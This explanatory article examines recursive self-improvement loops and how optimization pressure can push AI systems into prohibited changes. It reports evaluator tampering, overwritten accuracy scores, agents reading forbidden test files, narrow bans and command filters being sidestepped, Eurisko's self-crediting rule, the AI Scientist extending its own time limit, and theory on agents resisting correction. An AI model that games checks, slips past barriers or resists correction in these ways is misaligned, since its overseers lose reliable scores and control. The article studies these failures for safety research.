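# Recursive self-improvement and whether optimization pressure pushes AI systems toward prohibited changes

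## Self-improvement loops, scores and prohibited changes

Some AI systems improve themselves by trial and error. The system proposes a change to its own code, instructions or training, a program scores the changed version's performance, and the change stays if the score goes up. When the improved version also makes the next improvements, the process is called recursive self-improvement. A change can, however, raise the score without improving performance. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes a batch of edits that is harmless except for two lines, which replace the system's actual accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves the result to disk. If the designers had prohibited changes to the scoring code, this edit would break their rule and still earn the highest possible score. A procedure that keeps whatever scores highest will keep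 the edit, and later versions will start from code that contains it. This can happen even if the model that wrote the two lines did not intend to cheat.

### How a loop works and what it can change

A self-improvement loop is a process that proposes changes to an AI system, scores the changed versions and keeps some of them for the next round. One of the simplest public examples is autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) released for people to leave running overnight. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model (the proposal), trains that model for five minutes (the run) and checks the result (the score). It keeps or discards the edit (selection), and the next edit builds on the ones it kept (inheritance). A version's lineage is the chain of earlier versions it descends from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the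 method's success to an unambiguous signal, since the model's error on validation data either fell or did not. However, a lower error alone does not show whether the model improved or the way of computing the error changed.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, put the loop into a formula. They describe the system in round *t* as a pair, Aₜ = (Mₜ, Hₜ). M is the language model with its internal parameters, or weights. H is the harness, the code around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and control flow. One round of improvement is then

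Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

where P generates a candidate, F returns the candidate together with feedback on it, and R decides what to retain. What the designers want enters this formula in only two places, the feedback F and the acceptance rule inside R. Anything they care about but did not write into one of the two has no effect on which version survives.

The evaluator is the part that computes the score. It may be a test suite, a proof checker or another language model acting as judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that the evaluator is the bottleneck in every branch of the field. Self-training works when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, and degrades otherwise.

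Loops differ in how deep their changes go. Most of the examples below come from Zhou and colleagues.

| What changes | What the loop does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Rewrites the task instructions in the light of earlier runs | GEPA |
| Memory | Stores strategies drawn from successes and failures | ReasoningBank |
| Harness code | Edits the program that runs the agent | Darwin Gödel Machine |
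| Training code | Edits the script that trains a model | autoresearch |
| Training data and weights | Generates training material and fine-tunes the model on it | SEAL |
| The loop itself | Edits the agent that proposes the improvements | Hyperagents |

Much recent work keeps the model fixed and rewrites the harness. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides a harness into four editable parts: context and memory handling, control of the agent's turns, the tool interface, and the checks that run before the agent stops. Several loops added a mandatory test run before the agent can declare itself finished, which raised solve rates more than almost any other change. But a loop that is allowed to edit the agent's checks is already writing code that decides whether work passes, and only the evaluator's placement separates those checks from the official score.

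### When self-improvement is recursive

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and predicted an "intelligence explosion". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) traces the concept of recursive self-improvement to this passage, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) follows it through two later writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on "seed AI" in the 2000s, reserved the term for improvement in the ability to improve, as opposed to better performance at tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was a design for a program that could rewrite any part of its own code if it first proved that the rewrite was beneficial. Today's self-improvement loops mostly use a measured score instead of a proof.

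In Autoresearch, an agent edits the code that trains a small model. The agent itself runs on a different and far more capable model, so a successful night does not make the agent better at research. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, a coding agent edits the program of a coding agent, and the edited version can make the next edit.

Definitions differ in what else they require. Zhou and colleagues require only that a system modify itself, retain the changes and use the result in later rounds. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) is stricter: from the same starting point and with the same budget, each updated improvement procedure must produce a better system than the previous procedure did, and the gain must extend to tasks that the procedure never saw. Some systems fall in between. Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, a method for evolving harnesses, carries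 accepted edits and their history forward, but its outer procedure stays fixed, as *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) points out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts an arrangement of agents, people, evaluators and computers as recursive, not only a single program that rewrites itself, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

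Ordinary AI-assisted programming is different from recursive self-improvement, however much code the AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Yet Anthropic holds that recursive self-improvement, which it defines as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor, has not arrived. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly describes agents carrying out well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher days, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

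Chen and colleagues distinguish AI-assisted coding from a closed loop by who validates each change. In AI-assisted coding a person reviews it, while in a closed loop the system generates, validates and applies its own changes. Conitzer doubts that this distinction will stay sharp, because people may keep approving steps they no longer understand. It is still the right distinction to examine for prohibited changes, because the two-line edit has to get past a human reader in AI-assisted coding but only an evaluator in a closed loop.

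### Three forms of the same rule

One possible rule is that an agent must not alter the script that computes its score. Designers can write this rule as an instruction in the text the agent receives at the start. They can make it a penalty, with a monitor that compares the script before and after each round and subtracts ten points from any version of the agent that changed it. Or they can build a barrier by keeping the script in storage that the agent can't write to.

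An instruction takes effect only if the model follows it. Anthropic explains in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that written instructions influence what the model tries to do, while separate permission rules, enforced by the software, determine what it can do. Elsewhere in the documentation, it describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration".

How well an instruction prevents cheating depends on the model and the wording. For *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) took 89 programming tasks, put the solution and tests in a folder the agent could access, and recorded every access to those files. With no warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs. A general request to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, a hint about an information leak to 5.7%, and an explicit ban on reading solutions or tests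 to zero. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 47.7% with no warning to 59.8% under the general request, and it still opened the files in 16.3% of runs when the prompt forbade reading that specific folder. A third model, GLM-5.2, ran the scripts in the folder, then reasoned that the ban covered reading their contents but perhaps not running them. Nothing carried over from one task to the next, so the figures show how well the wording works in a single run, not over a long search. Roth and colleagues consider the general request the realistic case, since designers cannot name a loophole they have not found.

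A penalty doesn't stop the loop from keeping a prohibited change that gains more points than the penalty removes. If altering the script adds thirty points and the penalty is ten, the altered version still finishes twenty points ahead, and the loop keeps it. If a monitor catches only half of the alterations, the average penalty falls to five points.

A barrier does not depend on the model's choices or on the size of the gain. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) observed agents doing machine-learning work try to tamper with the evaluator in about half of ordinary runs, and locking the evaluator eliminated these attempts. But a barrier covers only what its builders made it cover. In Claude Code, a rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push" does not catch "git -C . push", which performs the same operation. For firm restrictions, Anthropic directs users to sandboxing,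 which limits the program's access to files and the network however the command is written.

### Scores, hacks and attempts

A self-improvement loop optimizes a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. For example, accuracy on a set of coding problems stands in for programming skill. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without achieving what it was meant to measure. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes it as meeting a task's formal requirements while violating its intended objective. A program that contains a lookup table of answers to the visible tests is a reward hack, even though the tests remain intact and report correctly.

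Tampering goes further by altering how results are produced, measured, recorded or selected, so that they no longer show what they are supposed to show. The overwritten accuracy is one example. *L3M* (2026), which proposes a design for agents whose software carries mathematical proofs of its properties, describes another. An agent with access to the specification can weaken the statement of a theorem until the proof succeeds.

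A hack or an act of tampering is also a prohibited change only if the designers ruled it out. If nobody forbade lookup tables, the lookup table games the score without breaking a stated rule. Calling a hack deceptive requires evidence of purpose, and some reward hacks are not concealed. In one of the unwarned runs that Roth and colleagues recorded, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read the planted tests, matched its program to them, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without using them. Wang and colleagues accordingly label tampering from observable differences in the code, without reference to what the model intended.

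Two rates describe how a prohibition is holding up. The attempt rate is how often a prohibited change is tried, and the success rate is how often it takes effect. They are linked by simple multiplication:

success rate = attempt rate × share of attempts that take effect

A perfect barrier sets the last factor to zero, so the success rate is zero regardless of the attempt rate. For this reason, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) defined attempts and successes separately in *SWE-Marathon*. They gave agents 20 software projects with limits of two to ten hours each and collected 1,300 runs. Before release, they had used an adversarial agent to look for shortcuts in the tasks and had closed the ones it found. In 13.8% of the runs, an agent still tried to exploit the environment or the checks. A run counts as an attempt as soon as the agent tries this, but as a success only if the submitted work contains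 a deliberate bypass and still earns the reward. Checks that caught every bypass would therefore reduce the success rate to zero but leave the attempt rate at 13.8%. A language model helped to identify the attempts, so the figure depends on what it detected.

Attempt rates from different studies are hard to compare. Desai and colleagues count runs, whereas *RecreationWorld* (2026), a test environment for agents that operate computers, counts every suspicious operation, blocked or not. A single run can therefore add many attempts to *RecreationWorld*'s total.

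A high attempt rate matters even while the barrier holds, because a loop makes many proposals and only one attempt has to succeed. Suppose 13.8% of proposals contain an attempt, the barrier fails against one attempt in a hundred, and attempts are independent. Each proposal then has a 0.138% chance of containing a successful attempt. Over 500 proposals, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.00138)⁵⁰⁰, or about 50%. If the resulting version has the top score, its descendants inherit the prohibited change.

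## Why a prohibition comes under pressure

Optimization puts pressure on a self-improvement loop to make a forbidden change only when that change would raise the score. In a simple enough problem, basic calculus gives the exact size of this pressure.

### The price of a limit

Suppose a loop chooses how many hours of computing time, x, an agent spends on each task. Extra time improves the answers but also delays them, and the resulting score is 10x − x². The designers forbid more than three hours. The best permitted choice is x = 3, which scores 30 − 9 = 21. Without the rule, the score peaks at x = 5, where its slope, 10 − 2x, is zero. The score there is 25, so breaking the rule gains four points.

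The shadow price is the rate at which the best achievable score rises as the limit loosens. With a limit of c hours (and c below 5), the best permitted score is 10c − c², which rises at a rate of 10 − 2c. At c = 3, the shadow price is therefore 4 points per hour. Moving the limit to 3.1 hours raises the best score from 21 to 21.39, a gain of 0.39 points, close to the 0.4 predicted by the shadow price. The total gain from ignoring the limit is also 4 points, but this is a coincidence, and the two numbers differ at other limits below 5 hours.

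| Limit (hours) | Best permitted score | Gain from ignoring the limit | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

At a limit of six hours the shadow price is zero, because the best choice is five hours with or without the rule. A rule is under pressure only where breaking it would raise the score, so a long record of compliance may mean only that the agent never had anything to gain by breaking the rule. But if better tools changed the score to 14x − x², the best choice would move to seven hours, and the six-hour limit would have a shadow price of 2. Self-improvement can therefore put pressure on rules that earlier versions of the agent had no reason to break.

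The shadow price also shows how large a penalty must be to remove the gain from exceeding the limit. If the designers subtract 3 points for each hour above the limit, the best choice is 3.5 hours, which scores 22.75 before the penalty and 21.25 after it, still more than the score of 21 at the limit. A penalty of at least 4 points per hour removes the gain.

The effect of a fixed penalty depends instead on how often a monitor catches violations. With a penalty of 20 points and the limit back at three hours, breaking the rule gains 4 points before any penalty. If the monitor catches 10% of violations, the expected penalty is 2 points, which leaves a net gain of 2. At 30%, the expected penalty is 6 points, which leaves a net loss of 2. The gain and the expected penalty are equal when the monitor catches 20% of violations.

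However, an expected penalty deters violations only if the process compares average scores. A loop that scores each version once and keeps the highest scorer compares single results. At 30% detection, seven out of ten violating versions avoid the penalty and score 25, and each of them beats the compliant version's 21. Checking the remaining versions again in later rounds helps, because five independent checks would have an 83% chance of catching a violation at least once. But if the monitor has a blind spot, the checks are not independent, and it will miss the same violation all five times.

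### How repetition finds a forbidden edit

None of this requires the proposals to aim at the forbidden change. Suppose a model proposes edits to an agent's code, and 1% of its proposals happen to include a forbidden edit. The chance of at least one such edit in 80 steps is

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 55%

At a rate of 1% per step, the chance that the edit has occurred passes 95% at step 299. Halving the rate to 0.5% only delays the edit, so the chance reaches 50% at about step 139 instead of step 69.

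Selection then gives a rare event a lasting effect. Once the loop has kept an edit that raises the score from 21 to 25, removing it would lower the score to 21 again, so the same rule that accepted the edit rejects the repair. The edit stays unless another lineage reaches a higher score without it.

If a barrier blocks the edit instead, what happens next depends on whether the proposer learns from the rejection. A fixed model that receives the same prompt in every round and includes the edit in 1% of its proposals at the start will still include it in 1% after a thousand rejections. To lower this rate, the designers have to feed the rejections back to the model, for instance as a note in the agent's memory or as a penalty in training.

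Feedback can work well. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe a model that learns early in training to avoid a particular hack because it was caught a few times, and then never tries a subtler version that would have escaped detection and scored higher. But feedback can also reveal information about the barrier. If an error message names the protected file, a capable agent can learn that the designers consider that file important.

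### Chance, selection and planning

Prohibited changes can come from chance, selection or planning, and each calls for a different remedy. A process that generates many different edits will sometimes produce a forbidden one by chance, whether or not that edit is rewarded. Selection keeps and multiplies the edits that score well, including any forbidden ones. In planning, an agent predicts that a forbidden change would bring it closer to its goal and chooses the change for that reason.

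Selection is the pressure easiest to mistake for intent. Mallen and Shlegeris analyse it for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to numerical rewards. Their basic principle is that a pattern of computation inside the model gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it selected. The pattern need not represent the reward or any long-term goal, and may be as narrow as a tendency to close every bracket in a program. If disobeying an instruction earns a higher training reward than obeying it, training favours the patterns that produce the disobedience.

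In one of Mallen and Shlegeris's examples, a model wants to increase the reward stored in a log file, but editing the log gives it no advantage in training if the training program takes its reward from somewhere else. Similarly, overwriting an accuracy figure helps a version of an agent survive only if the loop uses that figure to select which versions to keep. If the loop used a figure stored elsewhere, an agent could still edit the file, but the edit would not help its version survive.

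Selection can also reinforce a behavior only after it has occurred, by chance or through planning. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning certain hacks that would have earned reward, because the models never tried them during training.

| Source | When the forbidden change appears | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | At a steady rate from the first round, whether or not it pays | Changing the proposer or its instructions |
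| Selection | More often in later rounds, if it pays | Removing the gain, or discarding affected versions |
| Planning | Once an agent notices the gain | Removing the gain, reliable detection, or a goal that includes the rule |

These differences make it possible to test for the source. If the designers remove the payoff from a forbidden edit and the attempts continue at the same rate, planning for that payoff probably does not explain them. If attempts are already common in the first round, selection within the loop cannot have caused them. Roth and colleagues' runs, for example, were separate, so selection across runs cannot explain why some models opened the planted solutions. Those models did so by chance, by planning or out of habits from earlier training.

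### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

The mathematical work on planning concerns an extreme case, an agent that can change its own objective at any time. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with a utility function, a rule that rates each situation between 0 and 1. One part of each action affects the world, and the other sets the agent's utility function for the next step. The agent maximizes the sum of its future ratings, discounting each later step by a factor γ.

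Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future, and Everitt and colleagues compare three designs.

- The hedonistic agent rates the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
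- The ignorant agent rates the future with its current utility function and assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, even after a rewrite.
- The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it takes into account that a rewrite would change how it acts.

Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.9, so a rating of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose also that honest chess earns an average rating of 0.6 per step, for a total of 6. After the rewrite, the agent has no reason to play well, and its moves earn only 0.1 per step by the original standard, for a total of 1.

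| Agent | Value it expects without the rewrite | Value it expects with the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent, and may rewrite by accident |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Declines |

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a general result for each design. For the hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal, because no plan can be worth more than the maximum rating at every step. The ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two plans that differ only in how they modify the agent, so it may damage itself without expecting any loss. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy (its rule for choosing actions), every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. This is because, at each step, switching to a worse policy would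 itself be a suboptimal action, which an agent that has acted optimally so far does not take.

The realistic agent leaves its goal alone even when it has full power to alter it, but the theorem protects only what is in the utility function, not a prohibition stated elsewhere. Suppose the function is the score from the computing-time example, and the three-hour limit appears only in a separate instruction. The agent then disobeys the instruction without changing its goal, because disobeying gives 25 and obeying gives 21.

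The theorem also does not protect the measurements that feed into the goal. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess agent might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports rewards for games the agent has not won. The utility function would be unchanged, but its inputs would be false. In a self-improvement loop, this corresponds to an agent that keeps the goal of a high score but edits the evaluator.

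A realistic agent can still violate a ban on self-modification. Under the theorem, the agent may make any rewrite that leads to equally good actions, and it may break ties arbitrarily. Everitt and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because some rewrites merely make the program faster. But if designers have forbidden all changes to the agent's code, even a harmless change breaks the rule.

Writing the rule into the objective can make obedience the better choice. If the utility function subtracts 20 points for any violation, disobedience is worth 5 points instead of 25, and obedience is worth 21. But the deduction has to depend on the violation itself. If it depends on an alarm from the monitor, an agent that can switch the monitor off can break the rule and still get 25.

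If designers leave a rule out, they may also find it hard to add later. A realistic agent judges the correction by its current goal, and under that goal a future version that obeys the limit loses four points. The agent therefore has a reason to resist the correction. Everitt, Filan and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, and add that an agent keeping its goal unchanged offers little reassurance if the goal was wrong from the start.

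An AI system may come to resist correction without anticipating it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that receives task reward and human correction. Over time it edits its update rule so that corrections count for less while task reward still counts fully. It continues to perform well on its task, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. The argument is mostly theoretical, supported by a small synthetic study. If it holds for larger systems, a self-improvement loop could weaken the effect of the corrections designers would use to introduce a new prohibition, and ordinary performance tests would not reveal this.

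### Barriers as obstacles to a goal

The idea that a capable system would protect its goals goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses "drives" for tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless designers explicitly counteract them. Self-improvement is one of them. A system that makes its algorithms more efficient does everything afterwards better, so the gain from one change accumulates over its whole future. In the terms of the computing-time example, a ban on self-improvement has a very high shadow price for any system that plans far ahead.

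Omohundro concludes from this that a ban on self-modification will not hold. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference presentation of the argument, Omohundro (2009) considers two ways of imposing one. The first denies the system access to its own machine code, and he expects an intelligent system to treat this barrier as a problem to solve. The second gives the system an aversion to changing its code. The system could then build other agents to do the forbidden computations, or add a layer of software on top of its code and rewrite that layer instead.

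Omohundro describes systems powerful enough to look for such workarounds and act on them. Current agents do not always do so. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiments, locking the evaluator eliminated attempts to tamper with it. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to expect locking to become less effective as agents become more capable, but it does not show when that would happen or that every barrier must fail.

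His account also helps explain why systems with similar abilities might treat an evaluator in opposite ways. He expects almost all systems to protect the means by which they measure their success, because corrupted measurements would lead them away from their goals. The exception is a system whose goal is to maximize the measurement itself. If a chess robot's goal is to maximize the number of wins stored in an internal register, it can increase that number directly without playing chess. A goal that refers to actual wins does not have this weakness. Most self-improvement loops resemble the robot with the register, since they keep whichever version has the highest recorded score.

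### Paths from an action to the score

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) offer a way to find such weaknesses before building a system. They draw the system as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the agent's decisions, the state of the world, the reward function and the reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can and if doing so increases its reward. It can have such a goal only for things that lie on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward.

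In the diagram for a coding agent, the path the designers want runs from an edit to better code to a higher score. If the agent can write to the scoring script, a second path runs from the edit to the script to the score. Telling the agent not to use the second path leaves its arrows in place, while a working barrier removes the arrow from the edit to the script. The diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because a path may offer no gain, for instance if the score is already at its maximum.

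Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate the method with a small grid world. An agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area, and two settings determine whether each is worth +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds to be worth +1 and rocks −1, but the initial settings wrongly reward rocks. The agent can flip a setting by stepping on its tile. Visiting the user's tile sets both to their intended values.

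An agent that simply maximizes its reward sets both values to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the intended settings give a reward of 0 and the altered settings give 2. Designers can prevent this by having the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function, an idea that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. This removes the motive for inflating the values, but two versions of the idea lead to very different behaviour.

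One version of the agent foresees that a changed reward function would change its later actions, so it avoids the user, keeps the faulty settings and collects rocks. Like the realistic agent, it has the defect of protecting a mistake from correction. The other version plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user or seek out the settings. In the example, it passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds as intended.

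An agent is indifferent to correction of its reward function only if the function does not affect the world directly and does not assign value to its own future form. If other agents can read the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An indifferent agent will also do nothing to protect its reward function from accidental changes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a trade-off between letting users correct the function and having the agent protect it.

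An agent can also be designed to treat user feedback as evidence about what the user wants. In the grid world, such an agent would visit the user as soon as possible to find out. It has no incentive to bias the user's answer, but it does have an incentive to get more information, and might do so in unwelcome ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user. Removing the incentive to tamper with a reward function therefore doesn't prevent other unwelcome behavior.

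### The nearest unblocked strategy

Designers usually forbid the bad behaviour they have seen or can foresee. The system then tends to choose a similar behaviour that they did not forbid, which Yudkowsky calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". The standard account is *Nearest unblocked strategy* on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of AI alignment. According to this account, if a system's best option is X and the designers add a penalty that excludes X, the next-best option may be the most similar one that the penalty does not cover.

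Such a ban can have little effect on the computing-time score. If there is no general limit and the designers forbid exactly five hours, running for 4.99 hours still scores 24.9999, a loss of one ten-thousandth of a point. Forbidding everything from 4.9 to 5.1 hours still allows 4.89 hours and a score of 24.9879. Each patch leaves almost the entire gain available just outside the range it forbids.

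Arbital gives a longer example about an AI system whose goal is human happiness. It plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. As the system becomes more capable, it considers cocaine, then a new drug that no penalty covers, then using a separate machine to administer the heroin, then paying people to do it. The programmers add a new penalty each time. The system may behave well between patches, which makes it look as if the last patch solved the problem.

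Selection alone can produce this pattern, without an agent that plans. It can occur in any search where options close to the forbidden one satisfy the same criterion, provided that the designers cannot list all of those options and lack an exact statement of what they want. Listing them is possible in tic-tac-toe but not in a large codebase. A chess program needs no list of forbidden bad moves, because the rules define a win precisely.

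Coding agents usually meet these conditions. The text of both the "git push" filter and the ban that GLM-5.2 read narrowly covered less than their authors meant.

Arbital recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. In a self-improvement loop, that could mean letting the agent edit only three named files. An unforeseen edit to a fourth file then fails by default. However, the list also excludes useful changes that nobody thought of, and the agent can still misuse the three files.

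Developers of coding agents already combine a score with lists of forbidden commands and written warnings. A commenter on the Arbital page agreed with the argument but doubted that it describes a real danger. The commenter thought that a system that maximizes some quantity subject to a list of improvised penalties looks so obviously unworkable that sensible developers would build something else. This may be right about future superintelligent systems.

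### The objection that models do not maximize reward

Much of the theory above assumes an agent that calculates which action will bring the most reward or utility. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents. During training, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations need not be about reward.

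Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever was active in the robot at the time, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button exists and that it could press the button itself. It has no particular reason to do so, because training has strengthened thoughts about trash, not about the button. A robot that cares about clean floors might even avoid the button, since pressing it could make the robot care about buttons instead. Everitt, Filan and colleagues' realistic agent reasons the same way, but here the goal is one that the robot acquired in training.

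One reply is that training selects models with high reward, so it should eventually select models that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures whose main aim is genetic fitness. If a robot receives its reward only on reaching a goal, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal, and if the goal is the only red object in the room, it selects for reaching red objects too. The reward alone does not determine which of these the robot will pursue.

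The objection challenges the assumption that a trained agent plans to increase its reward for its own sake. A model could still propose a prohibited change by chance, and the loop could still select it, because the loop compares the scores of finished versions and keeps the best one, regardless of what happened inside the model that wrote them. Turner similarly concedes that if an AI system happened to press its reward button while exploring, training would make it more likely to press the button again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the system can understand what pressing it would do.

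Turner limits the argument to a family of training methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly, without a separate model of the world. He also says he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards, tests and scores, so it may start with thoughts about them that further training can strengthen. Whether this produces reward-seeking models is an empirical question.

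An agent can also plan to raise its score even if training never gave it a desire for reward. The designers of a self-improvement loop often tell the agent to get the highest score it can, and an agent that follows this instruction may plan a forbidden edit because the edit serves the assigned task. An agent that cares about the task itself may also disobey. Turner's robot may have no interest in its button and still enter a room that its owner has declared off limits if the trash is there.

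## Programs that rewrote their own code, from Eurisko to the Darwin Gödel Machine

### Eurisko and the rule that credited itself

In the early 1980s, a program called Eurisko wrote a rule that earned a very high rating without contributing anything. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains how this happened and what its author did about it. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built Eurisko to make discoveries in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and war games. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that pair a condition with an action. Each heuristic had its own database entry, in the same format as the entry for a mathematical set or a weapon, so heuristics could examine and modify other heuristics and write new ones.

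In circuit design, Eurisko ran much like a modern self-improvement loop. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes a cycle in which the program generated a new device, worked out how it would behave, and evaluated the result.

Eurisko gave its entries a rating called Worth, from 0 to 1000, and adjusted it with experience. In a war game about futuristic fleets, the energy gun started at 500 and fell to 100 because simulated battles showed that enough armor made a ship immune to it. A separate rating recorded how useful an entry had been to the program itself, for example how many interesting analogies it had led to and how little computing time it had wasted. The energy gun lost 100 points on that scale after attempts to compare it with other weapons produced nothing useful. Eurisko favored rules with a higher Worth when other considerations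 were equal.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly climbed to almost the highest possible rating, 999. Lenat could not see what it was doing so well. After monitoring it, he found that whenever a new conjecture received a high rating, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was tampering, because it falsified the record of which rules had been useful. It was probably not a prohibited change at the time, since Lenat mentions no earlier rule against it. It was not deceptive either, because H59 was only a condition followed by an action and did not represent what Lenat would believe. A rule that happened to add its own name received credit, which is enough to explain its rating.

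This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, which would have included any safeguard Lenat added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. He had originally hoped that Eurisko would improve even its own control code, but its attempts had always produced bugs.

A second fault disappeared by luck. Eurisko produced a heuristic stating that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Eurisko happened to choose that heuristic as one of the first to eliminate. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that the design guaranteed this order.

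Eurisko's best-known success came from exploiting a game's rules without breaking them. In 1981, Lenat won a national war-game tournament with a fleet that Eurisko had designed. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a very different fleet that exploited the new ones. Lenat was content with these loopholes because his goal was to win the tournament, not to learn about naval warfare. When a benchmark stands in for general ability, a high score is rarely the goal itself.

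Lenat also supervised the search. After about every 12 hours of running time, he reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. A heuristic with an undeserved rating therefore survived only if both he and the program failed to catch it. He put his own share of the tournament victory at 60%.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, runs with much less supervision. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes how language models propose an idea, edit a supplied program to test it, run the experiments and write up the results. Another model reviews the paper, and its scores can guide later ideas. The system edits the code of its experiments, not its own code, so it is not an example of recursive self-improvement. Lu and colleagues suggest research on its own code as a possible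 next step.

Each experiment had a time limit. If a run exceeded it, the system passed the error to a coding assistant, which could try up to four more times to fix the program. In some cases the assistant tried to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behavior, reports a change in the limit from two hours to four.

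It is unclear whether this was a prohibited change. Lu and colleagues call it bypassing "the experimenter's imposed constraints", but they don't mention any instruction to leave the limit alone when they describe the incident. The limit was there to stop long experiments, and they acknowledge doing little to restrict what the generated code could do. The incident is good evidence that a model will try to remove an obstacle, but weaker evidence that it will disobey an explicit ban.

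The same tendency was sometimes useful. Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their starting programs, and in every run that went on to produce a paper, the coding assistant found and fixed the error. The assistant handles both a missing folder and an expired time limit as errors that stop the experiment. To handle them differently, it would need some indication that the designers had intended only the time limit.

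Some of the system's ideas also produced false gains. In a few language-modeling experiments, information about later text leaked into the model's predictions and made its error look lower than it was. The AI Scientist has since improved. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* describes a paper by the system that passed peer review at a workshop, although the system's papers do not consistently reach even that standard.

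Designers can also fail to state a limit because it seems obvious. Dharna and colleagues describe an AI controller for a fusion reactor that kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists feared it would break. The controller had no information about the strain, and its objective did not include it. The team removed the coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it.

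Dharna and colleagues conclude that a system will go outside its intended limits if that lets it reach its goal. They chose their cases for being surprising, so their evidence does not support such a general claim. Estimating how often systems cross a limit requires counting the ordinary proposals too.

### How often proposals dropped a protective setting

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, made such a count. Their system starts with an "improver", a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some code and returns the version with the highest score. They then apply the improver to its own code. If Iₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, û its scoring function and L the language model, then

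Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

An improver's score measures how well the programs it improves solve a set of test problems. Zelikman and colleagues do not regard this as full recursive self-improvement because the language model itself never changes.

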